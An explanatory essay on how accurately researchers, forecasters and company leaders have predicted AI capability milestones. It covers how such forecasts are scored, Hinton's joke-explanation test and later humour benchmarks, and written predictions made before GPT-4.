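# How well people predict AI progress: the record of forecasts for capability milestones

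## What an AI milestone forecast is and how it is scored

In mid-2021 a group of professional forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best AI system would solve about 13% of MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. The best system solved 50%, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*.

An AI milestone forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. A capability milestone is something specific that an AI system can do for the first time, such as explaining a new joke or winning a mathematics medal. Researchers, professional forecasters and company heads have all made such forecasts. Enough of the deadlines have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened, but few people do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, opens *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* by complaining that many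 papers call progress fast, but hardly anyone states how fast it was or whether people predicted it.

Much of the record concerns large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Examples are GPT-3 (2020), PaLM (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a computer runs the network on a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters so that the correct word would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The network learns grammar, history and arithmetic, to whatever degree it does, because they improve its predictions. Nobody programs them in separately, which is one reason developers find it hard to know beforehand what a new model will be able to do.

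Scaling means making such a model with more computing power, more data and more parameters. Researchers found that results improve in a regular way as these inputs grow, and they call these patterns scaling laws. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, PaLM was no more advanced in design than GPT-3, but Google trained it on more powerful computers and it performed better. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives an estimate that the computing power available for training grows 3.6-fold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of it 3.0 times as productive each year, so the effective total grows more than tenfold a year.

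### Dates, scores and probabilities

The most familiar kind of forecast gives a date for a milestone, such as when a machine will fold laundry as well as the best humans. In a careful survey, respondents give more than a single year. Each respondent to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the researcher Katja Grace first ran in 2016, gives three pairs of a year and a probability (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). For example, a respondent might put a 10% chance on a machine folding laundry this well by 2020, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2040. The analyst then fits a continuous curve through each person's three points and combines the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls.

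Other forecasts predict the score that AI systems will reach on a benchmark by a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score and compare AI systems. MATH is a benchmark, and so is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a survey that opened in late 2024, asked for the best normalized score that would be reached by 31 December 2025 on the original seven tasks of RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems.

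A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Saturation can make a long-range score forecast obsolete well before its date. Scores on small benchmarks can also jump when a system solves just a few more problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a late-2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set held 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. The forecast was still far too low, but two or three problems accounted for most of the gap.

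The remaining kind of forecast is a probability that something will happen by a given date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven famous mathematical problems in 2000. The median answer was 60%. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

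Someone who names 2040 as the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached should also give a 50% chance when asked how likely it is by 2040. People are not that consistent. Alexander reports that Grace's 2016 respondents named 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images, but also put the chance of its happening by 2026 at 50%.

### Medians, intervals and the Brier score

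"Median forecast" has two senses, and most surveys use both at once. A single forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is as likely to exceed as not. A group's median is the middle value when its members' forecasts are ranked. Murphy and colleagues' panel, for example, forecast the share of American work hours in which generative AI would assist by 2030. The median expert expected 18%, which means that each expert gave their own median and 18% was the middle one. Each expert also gave a 25th percentile, a value they thought the outcome had a one-in-four chance of falling below, and the middle answer was 9%.

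A group median can hide wide disagreement. The median forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. Across the panel's questions, about half of the total spread came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

A 90% interval is the range in which a forecaster thinks the outcome will fall nine times in ten. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, asked his readers for such intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, whereas most surveys ask for a best guess. Intervals, unlike best guesses, can show whether a forecaster was overconfident. If far more than one outcome in ten falls outside the intervals, they were too narrow.

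Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. The median expert will also score 0.16 on the Millennium Prize question if the September 2026 solution holds up. If the event does not happen, the same 10% and 60% forecasts score 0.01 and 0.36. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by doing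 that.

A single score of 0.81 doesn't show that a forecaster is bad, since one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Someone who gives 10% to ten events, exactly one of which occurs, averages (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09 and is perfectly calibrated. If five of the ten occur, the average is 0.41 and the forecasts were too low. Squaring the error also means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 10% can expect an average of 0.09 from saying 10%, compared with 0.10 from saying 0% and 0.13 from saying 30%. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and Murphy and colleagues tie their panellists' pay to rules of this type.

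It takes many questions to tell good calibration from luck, and this is harder in AI because the questions do not resolve independently. One strong new model can settle a dozen of them in a month, so ten misses in the same direction may reflect a single misjudgement.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, and suggests comparing forecasters with one another on the same questions. Forecasters can also be compared with simple rules. One is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If AI systems beat the previous record on a certain test in eight of the last ten years, 80% is a sensible starting point for next year. Another is trend extrapolation, which continues a measured past trend. *What did forecasters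 get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of a 2022 tournament, compares the human forecasters with one algorithm that assumed no change and another that continued the current trend.

A forecast can't be scored until someone can say whether the event happened, which is decided by written rules called resolution criteria. Murphy and colleagues point out that without these rules, two people who disagree can each claim afterwards to have been more accurate. Even careful drafting sometimes fails, and they dropped a question about AI in school teaching because so many panellists had misread it. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that includes grades for its own past predictions, requires each prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline of about a year. It still uses a "partial" grade for cases such as a prediction that got the trend right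 but the company wrong. Questions can also take years to resolve. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined a set of forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, and counted 69 of 111 questions as unambiguously resolved by June 2023. Some of the questions ran for more than six years.

A forecast's miss can be judged by its direction, its size, and whether it showed overconfidence. The 2021 MATH forecast had a best guess of 13%, which was 37 percentage points too low, and it was overconfident because the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. A forecast with the same best guess but a 90% interval from 5% to 60% would have been too low by the same amount, but the miss would not have shown overconfidence because the interval included the actual score.

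The size of an error is the hardest of these to measure, because it depends on the unit. Todd notes that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so errors in percentage points look small early on and large later. Errors in forecast dates are measured in years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use a ratio. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

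### Whose forecasts

AI researchers know the systems best, but they haven't always thought about the questions that forecasting surveys ask. The 352 respondents to Grace's 2016 survey had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Alexander suspects that before the survey, many of them had worked on things like vision programs or robot arms that assemble cars and had never thought about when human-level AI would arrive.

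A superforecaster is a person selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. Most of those on Murphy and colleagues' panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They are practised at estimating probabilities but often have no special knowledge of AI. Forecasts from the general public serve mainly as a comparison, showing what an attentive outsider expected.

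The groups can differ a good deal on the same question. In the panel's spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The "experts" here include economists, policy specialists and industry staff as well as computer scientists, so they are not equivalent to the "AI researchers" in Grace's surveys.

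Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and investors to reassure. Their forecasts mostly come from interviews, and some are easier to check than others. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Mark Zuckerberg's guess that AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta within 12 to 18 months, which specifies a quantity and a deadline. It also includes Elon Musk's prediction that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

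The last group is independent forecasters, who publish detailed predictions outside any survey. Some, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and Todd, also grade their own predictions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sorts the experts into five types, each with its own weaknesses, and finds none of their forecasts especially reliable.

### Written forecasts and remembered surprise

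Much of what people believe about how predictable AI is rests on memory. Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who recalled having felt that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away and said that the progress had caught him "completely" off guard. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a Senate committee that he and many others had been surprised by systems like ChatGPT. There is no reason to doubt either man, but a report of surprise can't be scored because it includes no date or probability. Someone who was surprised might earlier have put the chance at 30% or at one in a million.

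People's memories of what they expected are also unreliable. After they learn how something turned out, they tend to remember having expected it more than they did, which is called hindsight bias. Carlini (2024) observes in *You should forecast the future of AI* that in a fast-moving field it can be hard to remember what one thought impossible just a few years ago, and what one thought was about to be achieved but still hasn't been. Hindsight bias by itself would make people remember being less surprised than they were. An audience that wants to hear about a revolution encourages them to overstate their surprise, and one can't tell from the recollection alone which effect was stronger.

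Vague wording makes this worse, since a prediction that AI will "transform" medicine soon fits nearly any outcome. A registered forecast, written down with a number and a date before the event, avoids most of these problems. It can still be careless or badly worded, but its content can't shift afterward. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran the 2021 contest, writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that he had only anecdotal evidence that experts like himself had also underestimated progress. He therefore registered his own forecasts for the following year. Few of his colleagues had done the same.

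The apparent record also depends on which predictions people remember. They remember bold ones because they enjoy repeating them, especially when they fail. The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 it had settled five, with one hit and four misses, and all four misses had predicted that AI would do something sooner than it did. A reader of that collection would conclude that people expect too much of AI too soon. Todd worked largely from forecasts that whole panels had registered in advance, and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little.

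## Explaining jokes: a personal test of understanding, met in 2022

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, had a personal test for whether a machine understood language, which was whether it could explain why a joke is funny. In 2022, Google's PaLM convinced him that machines could do this, and he was alarmed. His surprise is well documented, but his earlier expectations are much harder to establish.

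### Why a joke seemed a hard test

Most jokes leave out the step that makes them funny. *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?* (Elson, 2025) gives an example from the comedian Bob Monkhouse, who hoped to die peacefully in his sleep like his grandfather, and not screaming like the passengers in his grandfather's car. To explain the joke, one has to work out that the grandfather fell asleep at the wheel, which Monkhouse never mentions, know that a car with a sleeping driver is likely to crash, and notice that "peacefully" suggested a bed. Elson, a psychologist, describes this as the incongruity theory of humour, in which a joke builds up an expectation and then breaks it.

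Other jokes need other kinds of knowledge. A pun depends on a word with two meanings or on two words that sound alike, and similar sounds are harder to recognize for a system that learns from written text. Topical jokes depend on facts about the world. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) cites a joke that new Teslas don't come with a new car smell but with an Elon Musk. To understand it, a reader has to know that Elon Musk runs Tesla and that musk is a scent.

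Hinton's reasoning was similar. He said in a 2026 podcast interview that to see why a joke is funny, "you have to understand quite a lot". His test was about explaining jokes, not recognising or inventing them. A program can often recognise a knock-knock joke from its opening words without understanding it, and many people who can explain a joke can't write one.

### PaLM and GPT-3 on the same jokes

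Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that it could give good explanations of new jokes not found on the web. The researchers had written the jokes themselves, so PaLM could not repeat an explanation from its training text. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it’s great at analyzing them* (2022) quotes their caveat that the jokes still shared "abstract premises" with existing ones, such as wordplay and reversed expectations.

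A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers gave PaLM two jokes, each followed by an explanation, and then a new joke with no explanation. They treated PaLM's continuation as its explanation of the new joke. This method is called two-shot prompting, and it does not change the model's parameters.

One of the jokes is a riddle about the difference between a zebra and an umbrella. The answer is that one is a striped animal related to horses and the other keeps the rain off. This is an anti-joke, since the listener expects a clever twist and gets two plain facts. PaLM's explanation, which Vice reprinted, called it an anti-joke and said the listener expected a funny answer. In an online comparison of the two models, GPT-3's explanation wrongly called the same joke a play on words, on the grounds that "zebra" and "umbrella" sound similar.

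In another joke, the speaker isn't scared of reading *War and Peace* because they once had to review the CL for an intern's whole project on the intern's last day. At Google a CL, or changelist, is a set of code changes that a colleague has to check. In GPT-3's explanation, CL stood for "command line" and *War and Peace* was the less confusing of the two. PaLM's explanation was that the novel is daunting because it is so long, and that reviewing all that code was worse.

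PaLM gave acceptable explanations of all five jokes in the comparison, and GPT-3, by a generous count, explained two. GPT-3 saw that a man had moved his flight by a day to avoid his stepfather's poetry reading, and it got the gist of a joke about losing an evening to a new language model. Among the three it missed was a joke about a girlfriend who is plainly a dog, which it read as a remark on how different people can be compatible. It is unclear whether GPT-3 had the same two worked examples as PaLM, which would have helped it. PaLM was much better on this small sample, but GPT-3 already showed some of the ability, unlike abilities that are said to appear suddenly as models grow.

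### Hinton's reaction and the missing date

Hinton was working at Google when it announced PaLM. After leaving, he discussed it at the University of Toronto with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. According to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, he said PaLM "could actually explain why a joke was funny". He said he was also shocked by how much faster neural networks can share what they have learned than people can.

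Hinton gave much the same account in the 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*). He said two things had made him realise how dangerous AI was. One was seeing chatbots, particularly Google's, that understood why a joke was funny, which "had always been a criterion for me".

PaLM very likely did impress him, since he has told the story consistently over several years. The word "always" is harder to check, because neither account gives a year by which he expected a machine to pass, or a probability that one would. Neither he nor anyone else seems to have published such a forecast beforehand. Google compared PaLM with earlier models and average human scores, not with a forecast, and the later studies of humour don't mention one either. The large surveys of AI researchers may not have included a question about jokes. The expectations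 Hofstadter recalled were about human-like minds in general, not jokes.

The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton in 1983, when neural networks were outside the mainstream of AI, offers indirect evidence about Hinton's expectations. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), Wright recalls assuming that people would have to deliberately build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. Modern language models work without that, and Wright doubts that even Hinton fully saw this at the time. If so, the leading advocate of neural networks did not foresee how well they would handle language. But this is Wright's impression four decades later, and we can't derive a forecast date from it.

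### How much a few good explanations prove

Google's announcement doesn't include a success rate for the jokes, so a reader can't tell how many the researchers tried or how many explanations they left out. Even if they tried only the five above, a model that explains 55% of such jokes would get all five right about one time in twenty. If they picked the best five from a longer list, an even weaker model could have produced those explanations.

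A demonstration that uses only real jokes also can't show whether the model would explain a joke that isn't there. The zebra and umbrella example comes closest to testing this, and GPT-3 failed it by finding a pun where there was none.

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested this systematically on seven models in *Pun Unintended*. They took 200 puns and spoiled each one in four ways. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". The spoiled versions replace "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick". The models had to decide whether each sentence contained a pun.

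GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the seven, had scored up to 93% on an older collection of puns, using a measure that penalises both missed puns and false alarms. Its accuracy on the spoiled puns ranged from 33% to 59%. It did worst on nonsense phrases that sound like the original, such as "brag gone", and accepted about two-thirds of them as puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models repair the joke and then judge the repaired version. Five native English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that in 66 of them the model had given a word a meaning that the rest of the sentence didn't support.

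This is good evidence that GPT-4o could mistake a sentence for a joke because it was structured like one, but weaker evidence that it didn't understand the real jokes. People also try to make sense of bad puns, and someone who hears "brag gone" in a sentence about fairy tales might reasonably guess the intended pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo also acknowledge that whether something is a pun is partly subjective, and that their new collections may contain some accidental puns.

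### Measuring explanations since PaLM

In 2023, Hessel and colleagues built an early set of tests from the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which readers send in funny captions for a cartoon. The models had to match captions to cartoons, pick the funnier of two captions, and explain why a caption was funny. They fell well short of people at picking the funnier caption. But that task measures taste as well as understanding, because a model might understand both jokes and still prefer the one that readers didn't.

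In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure only how well models explain jokes. Their benchmark, HumorBench, has about 300 cartoons, given to the models as written descriptions with captions. For each cartoon, the researchers listed one to three facts that any correct explanation must include, 499 in all. In one cartoon, a shark with a swimmer standing on its back asks another shark for help carrying the groceries, and the explanation must include the fact that the swimmer is the groceries. GPT-4o then checked each explanation against the list.

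The best model, OpenAI's o3, covered 87.5% of the facts, and several others covered about 80%. In a trial against human experts, the grader wrongly passed 15% of the bad explanations and wrongly failed only 6.5% of the good ones. Narad and colleagues therefore call the models' scores upper bounds, but most of the explanations were good, so the grader wrongly failed about twice as many as it wrongly passed. If the same error rates applied to o3, its true score would be about 92%, not 87.5%.

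Narad and colleagues selected the 100 facts that models missed most often, which partly guaranteed low scores. On these facts, o3 scored about 60% and GPT-4o 43%. Some of the failures are still striking. Only 40% of the models correctly interpreted the sharks' groceries. In another cartoon, an elf at a laptop is upset by a message from Santa that goes "way beyond jolly". No model identified Santa as a boss making an advance on an employee.

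Loakman and colleagues collected 600 jokes, half of them traditional puns and half popular jokes from Reddit, and had eight models explain each one. One of the researchers rated all 4,800 explanations for accuracy and completeness, and two outside raters checked a sample. GPT-4o did best, but no model was reliable on every type of joke. Puns on a single word with two meanings were the easiest to explain, and jokes about news and celebrities were the hardest, especially for small models. One joke was that teenage snackers had paid for a laundry brand's Super Bowl advertisement. The larger general-purpose models connected this to the 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, explained it as a joke about teenagers being messy eaters.

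All of these scores are old by the standards of the field. o3 came out in April 2025, and newer versions of a model generally beat older ones on HumorBench, so the best current models probably score higher. Even recent papers tend to test older systems. *PunGraph*, a September 2026 paper by Su, Huang and colleagues, reported that language models still struggle with puns, especially those that depend on sound. Its detailed analysis of such errors used a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and the large models it compared included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A much newer model, GPT-5.5, was used to help sort the paper's new collection of 5,730 puns into types.

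### Taste and invention

After PaLM, some of the attention moved to whether AI could be funny itself. The Next Web complained about this in a headline within days of the announcement. Inventing jokes is a separate ability from explaining them, so someone who had always cared about it isn't moving the goalposts by bringing it up. In arguments about whether AI is impressive, though, switching to it sometimes does move the goalposts.

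Sharing people's taste in jokes is a separate ability from explaining them. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, play rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity that people had already played online. In each round, the player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a prompt. The models chose the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. Even a system trained on people's choices managed only 20%. The data can't show how often two people would agree with each other, so it is unclear how much the models could improve. Pairs of models chose the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any model matched the players.

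Elson reports that people in several studies rated AI-written jokes about as highly as human ones, although many are still predictable. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry in a joke-writing contest for AI systems and includes some sample jokes. Given a headline about the EU's botched attempt to regulate AI, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the robot uprising was on hold because the killbots had to accept all cookies before firing.

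There is no agreed standard for when this ability counts as achieved. Landymore (2026), in *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*, retells a story from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee. Colleagues told him they had trained a version of Claude that had "solved" humour. He replied that they clearly hadn't, but the story includes no test that could have settled the argument.

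### What the joke test says about forecasting

Suppose someone had forecast in 2020 that AI had a 50% chance of explaining jokes by 2030. Whether that forecast was badly wrong depends on the resolution criteria. If one correct explanation of an original joke was enough, AI reached the milestone by April 2022, eight years before the median date. If the system had to score 85% on a benchmark of unfamiliar cartoons, AI reached it in 2025, five years before the median date. If the system also had to reject spoiled puns reliably, GPT-4o hadn't reached it. Hinton gave no public resolution criteria for his test, so even if he had forecast a date, it would have been hard to score.

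His surprise could also have come from either of two mistakes. He might have been right that explaining jokes takes broad understanding, but wrong about how soon machines would have it. Or he might have misjudged what the task requires, in which case passing it was less of an advance than he thought. Elson takes something like the second view and holds that language models understand nothing of what they produce, however good the output.

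HumorBench gives Hinton's view some support. The models that explained cartoons best also tended to do best on tests of scientific knowledge and abstract puzzles, and training a model to reason only about science, mathematics and code improved its explanations of cartoons. Explaining jokes therefore seems to draw on general ability, though these correlations cover only a handful of models. The spoiled puns are evidence against his view, since GPT-4o could write fluently about jokes and still mistake something that only resembled a joke for a real one. The first mistake seems to explain more of what happened, but the evidence doesn't rule out some of the second.

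Hinton's shock suggests that he hadn't expected the result as early as 2022, but it doesn't show how far off he was. This is also a single case, which people remember because a machine passed the test. In Toronto, Hinton said that AI was still terrible at telling jokes but that "we'll get there", and he gave no date for that either.

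## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: what people wrote down in advance

OpenAI announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In between, some bloggers and academics predicted in writing what larger language models would and wouldn't be able to do. We can compare their predictions with what GPT-4 did, which we can't do for Hinton's expectations about jokes.

### How big the change was

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so the share of wrong answers fell from 56% to 14%.

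Extrapolating from past scores would have helped little in 2020. The MMLU paper also tested three smaller versions of GPT-3, and all three scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. Only the largest version did better, and one score above chance isn't enough to show how steeply scores will rise.

OpenAI also gave its models exams written for people. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 213 out of 400 on the American bar exam, which OpenAI put at about the 10th percentile. GPT-4 scored 298, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile, and that percentile became one of the most quoted facts about GPT-4.

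The 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 was too high. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that 298 is near the 90th percentile only among people who sit the exam in February, most of whom have already failed it in July. GPT-4 would have been at about the 68th percentile in July, the 62nd among first-time takers, and the 45th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it would have beaten only 15% of those who passed, and even that is uncertain, because the people who graded its essays didn't use the official rubric. GPT-3.5 also drops, to about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, so the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 60 percentile points instead of 80. GPT-4 still cleared the most common pass mark of 270.

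On some tests, GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-3.5. Both were at the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, and GPT-4 did slightly worse on one high-school mathematics contest. Someone who had predicted a small change could cite these results.

### "Highly impactful, but banal"

The most carefully argued prediction of a small change came from nostalgebraist (2021), a blogger who ran a Tumblr bot on GPT-2 and similar models and had read tens of thousands of their outputs. The post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language tasks that GPT-3 could nearly do already, but they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, wasn't. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but "little will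 come of it".

Like the enthusiasts, he expected more computing power and data to keep improving the models' predictions of text, and he thought a model that predicted text perfectly would have most human abilities. But he questioned how quickly models would become more intelligent as computing power grew. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times as much computing, companies will soon pay for it, but if it takes a hundred successive tenfold increases, they never will.

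Enthusiasts argued that progress was fast because GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought the tests behind this claim were poor. OpenAI had mostly tested GPT-3 by showing it some solved examples and letting it continue. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task separately. Either GPT-3 was much smarter than the tests could show, or the extra size had added very little, and he didn't think anyone knew which.

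His own reading suggested that models improved gradually, going from seeming to understand something 10% of the time to 11% of the time, and hardly ever made a sudden jump. Larger models made sense for longer before they failed, but the failures were just as bad. In one sample, GPT-3 wrote a Harry Potter plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing. He wrote that this would still happen with GPT-4, but "a little less often".

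He drafted the essay in July 2021 and published it that November with corrections. One correction concerned BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In early results, performance on some of its tasks rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

He was right that the failures would continue, since OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors. His prediction about reasoning held up less well. GPT-3.5 solved 57% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and GPT-4 solved 92%, though OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. On the Advanced Placement calculus exam, GPT-3.5 scored 1 out of 5 and GPT-4 scored 4. Later models reason far better still, but their developers trained them specifically to do so, which makes them a poor test of a claim about size alone.

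In late 2022, after ChatGPT came out, he made a second prediction, in *gpt-4 prediction*, that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". He expected that for at least a year after its release, businesses would use it about as much as they used GPT-3 and for roughly the same work, such as advertising copy and some help with coding. His reason was that nobody knew how to use language models. He compared OpenAI to a company that had discovered nuclear fission and was selling it through a control panel with thousands of unlabelled knobs. He thought that training the model to behave like a helpful assistant would only hide the knobs, and that an ordinary office worker would give up if the first attempt failed.

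He was reluctant to define success precisely, but he wrote that either OpenAI would see the dramatic revenue growth it expected in 2023 and 2024 or his prediction would come true, but not both. Press reports at the time put the company's projections at $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Its actual revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, so he was wrong by his own test.

He did better by his other criteria. He had said he would be wrong if, for example, GPT-4 could write good, publishable novels or do all the work of a junior programmer, and it could do neither a year after its release. Much of the revenue came from individual subscriptions to ChatGPT, though he had thought that kind of chat interface would put people off. He seems to have been wrong mainly about how patient people would be with a tool that often fails.

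In the same post, he explains why he wouldn't make narrower predictions. No GPT model could yet understand Morse code, and he considered predicting that GPT-4 couldn't either. But abilities had appeared in an order that had little to do with how hard they seem to people. GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a good translator. He had no reason to think Morse code needed a model larger than GPT-4, and being right or wrong about it would have taught him nothing. This is a fair objection to a single narrow prediction, but a weaker one to a long list, which would at least show whether someone tends to expect too little or too much.

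### Marcus and Davis's list of failures

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, August 2020), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis published GPT-3's worst continuations of short story openings. In one story, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half and remove the top. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit.

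Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more". They thought it was only a little better than GPT-2 despite having a hundred times as much data. They set no date and gave no probability, but their argument implied that larger models of the same type would keep making such mistakes. They expected the objection that a different wording often gets the right answer, and they did get the answer that the juice was safe when they rephrased the story as a multiple-choice question. They responded that a user can't know beforehand which wording will work.

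They had deliberately chosen hard questions and dropped those that a text game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly. Even so, GPT-3 passed 71 of their 157 tests. Other people found that it could answer the questions GPT-2 had got wrong when Marcus tested it. One of them, in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, told the model that the text was a conversation with Stephen Hawking, then asked how many cookies there are if each of two plates holds one. GPT-3 answered, "Two, of course."

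By June 2022 Alexander thought that each time Marcus published a list of mistakes, the next model corrected most of them, and he based his forecast on this continuing. In *My Bet* he tried Marcus's old questions on a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strict the marking was, and by his count 4.5 of six GPT-3 failures. In its answer to the lawyer question, the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but now prepared an apology to the court.

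Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that his test could detect improvement but not deterioration, because he had used only questions that the old model got wrong. They ran 80 examples from their original set on the newer version, which succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, the old version had correctly answered seven, but the new one answered five. The bizarre answers had mostly gone, but many subtler errors remained. With so few questions, a difference of five percentage points is too small to distinguish from chance, so there may have been no improvement at all on their strict marking.

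Their criticism was sound, but anyone who relied on it in June 2022 to predict that GPT-4 would improve slowly would have been wrong. When GPT-4 came out, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it answered all 15 of the questions in Alexander's post correctly, though these were again only the known failures and not the full set of 80. Commenters worried that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 on the right answers, because the questions had been on the web for years. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had raised the same suspicion about GPT-3 a year earlier, after the model began giving the same sensible answer every time to a question it used to answer with nonsense. Alexander and one of the commenters on GPT-4 tried variations on the published questions and found that the models did as well on those, which makes cheating an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement.

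In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, his reply to Alexander, Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning if they had a day's unrestricted access to it. Alexander declined, explaining in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that he expected them to succeed. He would almost certainly have lost the bet. Within days of GPT-4's release, users found that it could misidentify the third word of a sentence.

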